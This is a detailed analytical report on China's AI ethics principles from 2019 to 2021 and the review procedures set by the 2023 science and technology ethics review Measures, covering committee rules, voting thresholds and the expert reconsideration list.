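# China's AI ethics principles and its science and technology ethics review system

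## The two sets of AI principles published in 2019

Between 2019 and 2021, expert groups close to the Chinese government published three statements on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI): the Beijing AI Principles, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (the Governance Principles) and the longer Ethical Norms. Government ministries then issued two sets of trial "measures", both of which require an ethics committee to review certain projects. The 2023 Measures cover all fields of research, while the 2026 Measures cover only AI.

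"Measures" (*banfa*) is a common Chinese name for rules that a ministry issues to the organisations it supervises. Such rules set out who must act and by what procedure, whereas a statement of principles describes what people should aim for and creates no procedure. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, describes the eight Governance Principles as "aspirational". Digital Watch's *China sets standards for AI ethics review and algorithm accountability* says the 2026 rules are a way of "operationalising" such principles through review.

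### The 2017 plan, MOST and BAAI

The two sets of principles published in 2019 followed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. The plan is primarily an industrial strategy. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council set a target for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. It also wanted the first ethical norms "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it wanted an initial system of laws, norms and policies and the ability to assess and control the security of AI, and by 2030 a more complete system.

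The plan's chapter on the subject is headed "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI", and later documents kept that order of priorities. In the chapter, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, and a code of conduct for AI product designers. In a separate passage on supervision, it asked industry to discipline itself and called for tougher action against data abuse, privacy violations and conduct "contrary to moral ethics". The 2019 statements covered self-discipline but not punishment.

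An office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) became responsible for carrying out the plan. In March 2019 MOST set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the expert committee). Its chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, described its job as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation, according to the background note in New America's *Translation* (2019).

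The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute for long-term AI research that also promotes data-sharing and open-source algorithms, according to Digital Watch's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. It is not independent of the state, because MOST and the Beijing city government back it. Its founding members include technology companies, as the German think tank MERICS explained along with the state backing in its 2021 report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*.

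### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released its principles on 25 May 2019. Some sources give 28 May, including New America and a reprint in a German data-protection journal (BAAI, *Beijing AI Principles*, 2019). That cannot be the date of the first release, because Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the release on 26 May and said it took place on Saturday, the 25th (*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, 2019). The lead drafter's institute also gives 25 May in its copy of the text (BAAI, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*).

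That lead drafter was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the principles on the day of release. Xinhua names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent only as members of that alliance, not as separate signatories. The State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the principles. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) infers from MOST's support for BAAI that the ministry had "very likely" approved them.

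The text has fifteen short items in three groups. Seven concern research and development and say, among other things, that AI should do good, serve humanity, be as fair and transparent as possible, and include people whom developers tend to overlook. Three concern use. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended, people affected by a system should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens, and they should receive training to help them adapt. The last five concern governance, and the first of these advises caution in promoting applications that could have a huge effect on jobs.

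The item "Control Risks" is in the research and development group, so it applies to the people who build AI systems. They should keep improving the systems' maturity, robustness (working properly under unusual or hostile conditions), reliability and controllability, to protect the data, the system itself and the surroundings in which it operates. That is a fairly complete list of where harm can arise. But the item only requires "continuous efforts". It sets no level of reliability that a system must reach before release and names nobody to check it.

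The "Harmony and Cooperation" principle calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations, regions and countries, in part "to avoid malicious AI race", a phrase it does not define. People usually worry that in a race, each developer will spend less time on safety than it otherwise would, because it fears that a rival will get there first. Shared governance is meant to reduce that fear. However, the principle does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and it fits awkwardly with the State Council's 2017 plan, which described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage".

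"Long-term Planning", the most forward-looking item, encourages research on the "potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". Augmented intelligence means machines that extend human abilities, AGI means a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, and superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people. Although the wording is weak (research "should be encouraged" and strategic designs "should be considered"), a body with ministry backing had identified the risks of superintelligence as a matter for governance in 2019.

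The drafters expected more specific texts to follow. Another item, "Subdivision and Implementation", invites detailed guidelines for particular fields and uses of AI.

### The Governance Principles

The expert committee published its eight principles on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing text. Despite its title, China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) cited experts who expected only an "instructive framework" for scientists and lawmakers. The table below lists the eight principles as worded in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), each alongside the closest items in the Beijing AI Principles.

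| Governance Principle | Main content | Nearest items in the Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | Human well-being as the aim; societal security and human rights as the premise | Do Good; For Humanity |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity; no bias in data, algorithms or products | Be Ethical |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Green development; smaller regional gaps; no data or platform monopolies | Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share; Education and Training |
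| Respect privacy | Rights to know and to choose; limits on the handling of personal data | For Humanity; Informed-consent |
| Secure/safe and controllable | Transparent, reliable systems that people can audit and trace | Control Risks; Be Ethical |
| Shared responsibility | Obedience to law; accountability; notice of risks | Be Responsible; Use Wisely and Properly |
| Open collaboration | Cooperation across disciplines and borders | Harmony and Cooperation |
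| Agile governance | Innovation together with early discovery of risks; research on future AI | Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

Most items in the Beijing principles have a counterpart in the committee's principles, but the item on employment does not. The committee also left out the warning against an AI race, which the Beijing principles gave as a reason for international cooperation, though it kept the call for cooperation itself.

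"Secure/safe and controllable" has two adjectives for one Chinese word, *anquan*, which covers both safety from accidents and security against attack. The committee asked for continuous improvement in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and wanted systems that people can "gradually" audit, supervise and trace. It also called for the ability to assess and manage AI security, which closely matches the State Council's target for 2025. There were technical reasons for the word "gradually". *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), a survey of the methods available at the time co-written by committee member Huang Tiejun of Peking University, reported that nobody could formally verify modern deep-learning systems at scale. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system's outputs meet a specification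 for every possible input. The survey found a similar obstacle to the fairness principle. Researchers had several definitions of a fair algorithm, such as equal treatment of groups and equal treatment of similar individuals, and some of these definitions conflict. A ministry that wanted to turn either principle into a testable requirement in 2019 would have had to choose a definition or test that the field had not agreed on.

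Under "shared responsibility", the committee listed developers, users and recipients of AI, and asked all of them for "self-discipline". Its firmest demand was that they obey the law, which they were already required to do. The committee also called for an accountability mechanism to settle who is responsible for what, but did not describe how it would work.

"Agile governance" means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. The committee wanted authorities to respect the "natural laws" of AI development and to promote innovation while finding and resolving risks promptly throughout a product's life. The corresponding Beijing principle, "Adaptation and Moderation", is more explicit about the motive, which is to match governance to the state of the technology so as not to hinder its proper use. This is defensible when nobody knows which risks will matter, but it also gives regulators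 a continuing reason to delay action.

The clause on advanced AI comes at the end of the same principle: "Continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The committee also asked that AI always develop in a beneficial direction. DigiChina's translation has "beneficial to society", but the Chinese text by the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (2019), the expert committee's English name for itself, uses "humanity" (*renlei*) instead of "society", and the verb "ensure" (*quebao*). AGI and superintelligence do not appear by name.

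The official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is worded more strictly than the Chinese in places, so readers who rely on it will overestimate the force of the principles. In the English, theft and leaking of personal information "should be strictly prohibited", where the Chinese verb is *fandui*, "oppose". The use of AI in illegal activities is also "strictly prohibited" in the English, where the Chinese has *fangfan*, "guard against". The English version also describes governance as "adaptive and inclusive", words with no equivalent in the Chinese passage.

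### How the two texts differ

The two texts differ most clearly in standing. One comes from a research institute, with endorsements from universities and industry, while the Governance Principles come from a committee that a ministry appointed. MERICS called the Governance Principles the "most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics to date", and MOST treated them as a national position. At BAAI's annual conference in October 2019, vice-minister Li Meng said that the committee and its principles showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019). AGORA lists the document as one that the central government "enacted", which overstates its status, because only the committee signed it and an expert committee does not make law.

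The two sets of principles also address their readers differently. The Beijing AI Principles are grouped by role, so developers can see which seven are meant for them. The expert committee's text addresses "various parties related to AI development" together and leaves the division of duties among them to a future accountability mechanism. On advanced AI, the Beijing AI Principles are more specific, naming AGI and superintelligence, while the committee's text uses a firmer verb.

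Neither text sets a penalty, requires reporting or creates an office to receive complaints. Where a principle overlaps with existing law, as with the theft of personal data, an offender may face punishment under that law, which would apply even without the principle. A developer who breaches only the principles risks some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of goodwill from a ministry that funds research.

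### The people behind both texts

Because the principles have so little formal force, much depends on who wrote them and whether those people had influence elsewhere. Zeng Yi, who led the drafting for BAAI and heads a research centre on AI ethics there, also sat on the expert committee. So did Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who was president of BAAI when it released its principles. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* records that Xue Lan, the expert committee's chairman, also belonged to the body that advises the government on the 2017 plan. Two of the expert committee's seven members came from companies, Zhou Bowen from the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi from Megvii, which makes facial recognition systems. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

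Qiao-Franco and Zhu studied this circle in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022). They used the idea of a "community of practice", a group whose members come to share ways of thinking because they work on the same problems together. This led them to focus on who takes part in policymaking, how participants learn from each other and how the group's make-up shapes its concerns, rather than on the wording of documents. They found that government actors cultivate and lead a relatively stable group from government, academia and the private sector.

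The committee's membership fits that finding, although it doesn't show whose views prevailed when members disagreed. MERICS gives the outsiders somewhat more credit. It describes several actors shaping Chinese AI ethics, including many scholars who hold their views sincerely, all within limits set by the party-state. It is unclear whether company members could have kept out a duty they opposed, because the text contained no enforceable duties and so gave them little to resist. MERICS did find a conflict of interest among companies that had pledged themselves to ethical AI but were selling facial recognition and ethnic profiling tools to the security services.

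### Comparison with principles from other countries

The Chinese texts resemble foreign ones in their main themes. BAAI researchers collected more than twenty sets of AI principles from around the world and analysed their topics. Wu and colleagues report five recurring themes: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. Both Chinese texts of 2019 include all five.

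In an essay for Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, Danit Gal likewise finds close agreement with international principles but also identifies unusual features, including the idea of harmony. The Beijing text refers to "Optimizing Symbiosis", which Zeng Yi traced to the Chinese philosophical idea that forms of life evolve in harmony instead of competition. The expert committee wrote of "human-machine harmony". Most foreign principles put humans at the centre and treat machines as tools. Gal goes too far in calling the Beijing text's long-term outlook unique, since the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute in the United States published in 2017, already had items on superintelligence and on avoiding a race that cuts corners on safety.

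The same words may have different meanings in Chinese and Western principles. Qiao-Franco (2023), in *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, argued that privacy, fairness and inclusiveness carry different connotations and philosophical assumptions in China than in Western countries. MERICS argued that "human rights" in the Governance Principles does not signal support for liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" means stability as the Communist Party defines it. The 2017 plan supports the second point, because in it the State Council praised AI for its use in "effectively maintaining social stability". MERICS also suggested that "human-machine harmony", read alongside the plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may be meant to prepare people for more surveillance. The evidence for this is thin, because the passage on public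 opinion is about publicising progress in AI and answering social and legal worries.

A third Chinese text from the same weeks came closest to the later review system. On 31 May 2019, an industry alliance under a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a draft pledge on self-discipline. Besides following the familiar principles, companies would "implement ethical reviews" under the draft, and the industry would supervise itself. Gal's essay described the article containing these proposals as unique both in China and abroad, if the pledge took effect.

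## The 2021 Ethical Norms and the gap between norms and practice

The expert committee published the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021, a little over two years after the Governance Principles, and wrote in the preamble that it wanted to "refine and implement" those principles. It had first done some research, drafted a text and asked for opinions, according to *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the notice from China's Ministry of Science and Technology that carries the full Chinese text.

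The Norms have 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: improve human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility, and learn about AI ethics. The committee also divided 18 specific norms among four kinds of activity, which it had not done in 2019.

| Activity | What it covers | Specific norms |
|---|---|---|
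| Management (Articles 5–9) | Planning, policy, law and technical standards; allocation of resources; supervision | Agile governance; setting an example; correct use of power; risk prevention; openness |
| Research and development (10–13) | Scientific research; development of technology and products | Self-restraint; data quality; safety and transparency; avoiding bias |
| Supply (14–17) | Production, operation and sale | Market rules; quality control; users' rights; emergency plans |
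| Use (18–22) | Purchase, consumption and operation | Well-meant use; avoiding misuse; no illegal use; feedback; skills |

### From principles to instructions

Article 7 says that people who manage AI, including officials, should define the limits of their power, set the conditions and procedures for using it, and protect the privacy, freedom, dignity and safety of the people affected. It also prohibits the improper use of power to infringe lawful rights. The Governance Principles contained no comparable limit on officials. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an archive entry with an English translation, describes the document as applying mainly to the private sector, but making laws and policy is government work. The weak point of Article 7 is the word "improper", because a police force with legal authority for a camera network can call its use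 proper. The committee also named no body to hear complaints.

Under Article 10, researchers should restrain themselves, build ethics into every stage of their work, review their own projects and not take part in AI research that violates ethics. (AGORA's English translation has "self-censorship" for this review. The Chinese term can mean that, but here it means reviewing one's own work.) Article 13 says more specifically that developers should "strengthen ethics review", consider the needs of different groups and try to avoid bias while collecting data and developing algorithms. In 2021 the committee did not say who should review a project, at what point, or what would happen if the reviewer objected, so a company could have counted a single internal meeting as a review. Ethics review later became a binding procedure under the 2023 Measures.

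The norms for suppliers come closest to ordinary consumer protection. Article 16 says suppliers should tell users clearly that a product or service uses AI, label its functions and limits, and give them a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode. An outsider can check most of this by opening the product, but can't check a laboratory's self-restraint that way. Article 17 says suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and plans to compensate losses, monitor their systems, respond to feedback, and be ready to help others lawfully intervene in a system. The committee did not set a response time or a level of compensation.

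"Use" includes buying and operating AI, so an employer that installs a system to manage its staff counts as a user. Under Article 19, users should learn what a system is suited to and what harm it can do, and respect other people's right not to use AI. Under Article 21, they should report security flaws, gaps in the law, and regulation that has fallen behind.

### Human control and final responsibility

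The Governance Principles, in DigiChina's translation, describe controllability as a quality of AI systems that developers should keep improving. The committee kept that idea in Article 12 of the Norms and added other qualities, including verifiability and predictability, but still said only that systems should gain these qualities "gradually".

Under Article 3(4), on controllability, humans should have full power to make their own decisions and the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and to stop an AI system at any time. AI should always remain under human control. The article is more exact than the 2019 wording because it specifies what control allows a person to do and when.

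CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates the passage as including a right to "terminate" a system's operation, while the translation in AGORA uses "suspend". The Chinese verb, *zhongzhi*, means to suspend or halt something under way, so the right does not clearly extend to shutting a system down permanently. AGORA's translation also uses "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates on autonomous weapons, where it usually means that a person has enough information and time to make a real decision. The Chinese text has no word for "meaningful", so a person who approves hundreds of machine decisions an hour without reading them might satisfy the Chinese wording but not AGORA's.

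The rights to refuse and to withdraw make sense for individuals, and Articles 16 and 19 set out related actions for suppliers and users. But the right to refuse is of little use if there is no other way to get the service. The committee asked for alternatives only "as needed", in a passage on vulnerable and special groups. It is also hard to see how someone could refuse a facial recognition camera in the street, which offers that person no service.

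The right to stop a system belongs to "humans" (*renlei*), not "users". A passenger should presumably be able to stop a self-driving car, but one customer cannot have the right to halt a system that serves millions of others. The committee did not say who may order such a system stopped, nor did it require anyone to show that a system can be stopped safely. MOST went further in its guidelines on the ethics of robot research, issued on 30 November 2026. Under these guidelines, developers should build in manual intervention and transfer of control so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

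Article 3(5) also states that humans are the "ultimately responsible entities", in CSET's translation. A company therefore cannot answer a complaint by blaming its algorithm. But the rule does not specify which human is responsible when a hospital buys a diagnostic system from one firm that trained it on another firm's data. The committee again left that to a future accountability mechanism and said only that people should not evade investigation.

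### Legal status

The Norms took effect on the day of publication. Article 23 makes the expert committee responsible for interpreting them and guiding their implementation, and Article 25 provides for revision as AI and the economy develop. The text was final, although AGORA lists it as "proposed" and "not yet enacted", which suggests a draft waiting for approval. It was not law, however, and CSET points out that it contains no means of enforcement and no punishments. Even the strictest wording, such as the ban in Article 20 on endangering national security, carries no penalty.

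MOST had chosen a lighter approach than other parts of the government. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) distinguished three approaches. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was writing rules for recommendation algorithms. A think tank under MIIT was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy" AI. MOST published ethical guidelines, encouraged large technology companies to set up ethics committees, and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought MOST's approach did not fit the government's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology companies, and that this mismatch could make the approach less effective.

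Article 24 invites government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms and measures. At least one local government has done so. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a set of instructions for ethics review in the city, cites the Norms as one of its bases, alongside national law and the 2023 Measures. It also lists AI "management, R&D, supply, use" among the activities that need review. These are the four categories in the 2021 Norms, so the Norms helped define the scope of a formal procedure even though they carry no penalties.

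MOST has also issued guidelines for particular fields, though it is unclear whether it did so because of Article 24. Its July 2025 guidelines on driving automation cover systems from emergency assistance to full automation and separate driver assistance from automated driving, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. That distinction matters to the person in the driver's seat, but it is too specific for a general text on human control. Guidelines on AI medical imaging followed in August 2026, according to 陈 (2026), *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging*.

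### The MERICS criticism

*Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati 2021), published by MERICS on 24 June 2021, found a large gap between broad principles and the standards, laws and company procedures that would put them into practice. It appeared three months before the Norms and more than two years before the 2023 Measures took effect, so its criticism applies to the 2019 principles and company pledges and does not cover how well formal review works.

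Few companies had turned their commitments into procedures. The facial recognition company Megvii had an ethics committee and a whistleblowing procedure, but one of the committee's listed foreign members said he had never joined, and it was unclear what, if anything, the committee had changed. In medicine, technology firms built most of the AI systems, so existing healthcare ethics committees had no authority over the developers. Some of those committees also lacked people who understood AI. Formal review can in principle fix both problems.

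The charge about surveillance is harder to answer. MERICS reported that several video surveillance projects in China required the ability to detect Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and that Megvii, SenseTime and other companies had links to the development of software for tracking minorities. Companies that depend on the security services for business have little reason or power to refuse such work. According to MERICS, the leadership may see no contradiction with the principles because it ranks national security and stability above individual privacy and rights. On that view, the principles protect people from careless companies, while the state remains free to use AI against those it regards as a threat.

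Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, read the Governance Principles in a similar way but with more sympathy. Comparing them with the European Union's ethics guidelines, they found that the Chinese privacy principle is aimed at companies and criminals, while the state keeps full access to personal data. They attributed this to a Confucian tradition of trust in government and wrote that Chinese citizens readily accept the arrangement. The evidence in the MERICS report makes such ready acceptance doubtful. In a 2019 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition, and one visitor successfully sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over face scans at the gate. These examples do not directly test trust in the police, but they do not suggest that the public is indifferent to privacy.

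### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that practice falls short of principles almost everywhere, as MERICS accepted, and that surveillance is not unique to China. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study in which 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. But those figures count every country that uses the technology at all, so a country with a few smart cameras in one city counts the same as one with a national system for tracking a minority. MERICS had objected to the scale and political purpose of the Chinese programme, which these figures do not measure.

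Soft norms can introduce ideas that regulators later make binding. The committee could set out a right to withdraw in 2021 without working out how every product should provide it, and regulators could adopt the idea later where the need was clear. Something like this happened with AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies published interim measures on human-like AI services, in force from 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion*. Providers must give users a convenient way to exit, GMT8 Press reported. This requirement closely resembles Article 3(4), but that does not prove the regulators took the idea from there. They had their own reasons, including concern about emotional dependency.

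Arcesati also saw the Norms as a step forward. She told Shen in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* that they were the government's first "specification" on AI ethics after a period of high-level principles, and called the thinking behind them "remarkably forward-looking". None of this resolves the complaint about surveillance, because the companion rules bind companies that provide a service, and none of them is a comparable successor to Article 7, the one norm that might restrain the police.

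### What Chinese scholars wrote

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) helps show whether Chinese academics saw the same gap. Zhu searched China's main database of academic journals for "AI ethics" and kept only articles from 2011 to 2020 in journals on a leading social science index. The search produced 328 results, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu removed the irrelevant ones, read the remaining 262 line by line, and coded the issues they raised, the real cases they used, the solutions they proposed, the guidelines they cited, and their authors' gender and institution.

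Privacy came up most often, with 99 references, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. Under equality, the most common complaint was that shopping platforms use algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same product. The discussion of agency included whether an advanced AI could be a moral agent, so people who had not drafted the 2019 principles also had some of the long-term concerns found in them.

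Zhu concluded that Chinese scholars preferred binding regulation to weak guidelines. Structural reform, which included ethics review committees, audits and penalties, had 73 references and new legislation had 69, compared with 52 for ethical principles. The ranking supports this conclusion, but the margin is modest and many authors proposed several solutions at once. The Governance Principles had made only a limited impression on scholars, who cited them 21 times, less often than the EU's data protection regulation (43) or Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (37).

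The sample has limits, some of which Zhu acknowledges. A search for "ethics" misses articles that use the word "governance" instead, and only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences. The sample period also ends before the Norms appeared, so the review does not cover how scholars responded to them.

The choice of examples is most relevant to the MERICS criticism. Google appeared 41 times as a case of unethical AI and Facebook 32 times, while the most cited Chinese company, ByteDance, appeared eight times. The articles contained very little discussion of systems started by the government, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu suggests that scholars may have avoided domestic cases to stay out of controversy, or that journals may have filtered out such articles, but could not tell which. Either way, the journals are a poor guide to what Chinese scholars think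 of state surveillance.

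## The 2023 Measures: how ethics review works

In 2021, the expert committee did not specify who should carry out ethics reviews. Ten official bodies did so in the 2023 Measures, which cover every field of research, including stem cells and software.

### From gene-edited babies to a general rule

In late 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. He had bypassed four institutions and used, or fabricated, one hospital's ethics review for an experiment in another, according to Joy Zhang and Ruipeng Lei's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* (The Hastings Center). Less than a year after the news broke, top Party and state bodies announced a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. The commission has since set up subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI, according to Caixin's *How China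 Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023).

The scandal is linked less directly to AI than to medicine. Zhang and Lei trace its influence mainly in separate review rules for medical and life science research, which the National Health Commission and other bodies issued in February 2023. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), a commentary on the general Measures, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin point to abuses of AI, including fraud, face-swapping and algorithms that overcharge existing customers.

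The plan for a general system of ethics review dates from March 2022. It appeared in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the 2022 Opinions), a joint document from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The document set out five principles: human well-being, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. It made universities, institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for the ethics of their own research and directed them to set up ethics committees. It also called for a list of high-risk activities and for outside experts to check the reviews of those activities.

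The 2023 Measures carry out that plan. Their ten issuers appear in CSET's translation of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023):

- MOST
- the Ministry of Education
- MIIT
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences
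- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology
- the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission

The Measures are dated 7 September 2023, were published on 8 October and took effect on 1 December. The military committee's place among the issuers suggests that the rules are meant to cover defence research. However, the Measures assign supervision to provincial departments and State Council ministries, which do not run military laboratories, and Article 3 leaves national security and state secrets to other laws.

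### Which projects and which organisations

Article 2 requires review of projects that involve human participants, human biological samples, personal data or laboratory animals. It also requires review of other projects that may create ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and of any others for which national rules require it.

An AI project can therefore come under the Measures because of the data it uses or because of what the finished system might do. Read literally, Article 2 covers almost any team that trains a model on customer records, since the ministries set no minimum size or level of risk. In practice the organisation has a good deal of discretion, because it uses its own risk assessment to decide whether a project is in scope.

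Article 4 requires an ethics committee only at organisations that work in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI and whose research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics. The ministries did not define "sensitive". The law firm Han Kun (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, regretted the omission, because companies need the definition to know whether the duty applies to them. For example, companies that make spam filters and companies that make companion chatbots all work in AI, but they have to guess whether their research counts as "sensitive".

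A company without an ethics committee must commission, in writing, another organisation's committee that meets the requirements to review any project within Article 2. The same applies to organisations whose own committee is not able to do the review, and to researchers who have no employer.

Ministries can also write special rules for their own fields, and under Article 54 those rules take priority if they fit the "spirit" of the Measures. Han Kun noted that the April 2023 draft was stricter and accepted only special rules "not lower than" the general ones. The change gave ministries more freedom to adapt review to their industries, as MIIT later did for AI.

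### An application from start to finish

The project leader first assesses the risks, using a method the organisation's ethics committee has written. Zhou and colleagues expected this to be difficult because ethical risk is hard to quantify and few methods exist. The nearest model they could suggest was the drug regulator's guideline on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines.

If a project is in scope, its leader applies to the committee. The application describes the project's purpose and plan, its possible ethical risks, the measures to control them and what the team will do in an emergency. It also covers funding, conflicts of interest, the researchers' experience and ethics training, consent forms, and the sources of any data, samples or animals. The leader signs a promise to follow ethical requirements. The committee then decides whether to accept the application for review.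 If documents are missing, it must ask for all of them at once.

A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, experts in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. Terms last up to five years and are renewable. At least five members, drawn from these categories, must attend a review meeting. The committee may invite outside advisers, who do not vote.

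A decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, which means four votes at the smallest permitted meeting of five. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the February 2023 medical rules, which require more than half of the *whole* committee. The difference grows with committee size. In a committee of fifteen, a medical project needs eight votes, while a project under the general Measures can pass with four if only five members attend. Zhou and colleagues considered the change practical for new or small committees outside medicine, though it also makes approval easier in large ones.

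The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to review it again after changes, or refuse it with reasons. It should normally decide within 30 days of accepting the application. An applicant who disagrees can appeal in writing, but only to the committee that made the decision.

After approving a project, the committee must check it again, normally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop it. The project leader must report changes that may alter the ethical risk. This reporting requirement matters for AI because a team may retrain a model or find a new use for it long after the first review, but it depends on the leader recognising that the risk has changed.

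The table sets this general procedure beside the other three.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Projects in scope, unless another procedure applies | At least five committee members; two-thirds of those present | About 30 days, with extensions |
| Simplified | Minimal risk; small changes to an approved plan; follow-up where little has changed | At least two members chosen by the chair | No separate limit |
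| Emergency | Public emergencies and other urgent situations | The committee, with a member or adviser from the field | About 72 hours |
| Expert reconsideration | Activities on the reconsideration list, after the committee has passed them | A government-organised panel of at least five; two-thirds of the whole panel | About 30 days |

"Minimal risk" means the ordinary risk of daily life or a health check-up, which is easier to judge for a blood test than for a recommendation algorithm. Under the simplified procedure, two committee members can approve a project but cannot reject it. If they oppose the project, have doubts or disagree with each other, it goes to a full committee meeting. The 72 hours for an emergency review include any expert reconsideration, and no one may lower the standard because the case is urgent.

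### The test for data and algorithms

Every project must show scientific and social value and a reasonable balance of risk and benefit. Article 15(5) adds requirements for projects that involve data and algorithms. Data handling must follow national rules on data security and personal information, and there must be suitable plans for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies. The design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems must follow the principles of "fairness, justice, transparency, reliability, and controllability". The committee also checks whether the ethical risk assessment is reasonable and whether the measures to protect users are adequate.

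The Chinese text from China's Ministry of Science and Technology also requires algorithms, models and systems to "meet relevant national requirements" (*fuhe guojia youguan yaoqiu*), a condition that CSET's translation omits. A committee therefore has to consider the internet regulator's rules on algorithms as well as the principles.

These principles are close to those of 2019, and the ministries still did not define them, so two committees may judge the same hiring algorithm by different definitions of fairness. Reviewers of research on people or animals have more concrete questions to ask, such as whether a participant would understand the consent form or whether the team could use fewer animals. For algorithms, the ministries required no particular test, document or level of performance. Unlike in 2019, however, somebody must now apply the principles to a particular project and vote on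 the result.

### Expert reconsideration

For activities on the reconsideration list, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The organisation must then ask the provincial department or national ministry in charge to arrange a second review.

The panel must have at least five experts, counting both peer experts and experts in ethics and law. CSET's translation of Article 28 implies a larger panel, with "no fewer than five peer experts" as well as the experts in ethics and law. In the Chinese text, the minimum comes at the end of the sentence, after both groups, so it applies to the whole panel. Members of the ethics committee that passed the project cannot sit on the panel. Approval needs the votes of two-thirds of all the panel's experts, again four out of five, and absent experts count in the total.

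The experts examine the committee's opinion more than the project itself. They ask whether the opinion complies with laws and ethical requirements and whether it assesses the risks fully and reasonably, considering "the actual situation of China's S&T development". That phrase allows a panel to count national technological needs in a project's favour. The panel can only agree or disagree, and the ethics committee then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. An organisation that goes ahead without passing both stages can be punished. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months instead of every 12.

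The list has seven items. Four concern biology and medicine: synthesising new species with a major impact, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genes of human germ cells or early embryos in basic research, and clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness. The other three concern AI, wholly or in part:

- "human-computer fusion systems" with a "strong impact on human subjective behavior, psychological or emotional states, or health"
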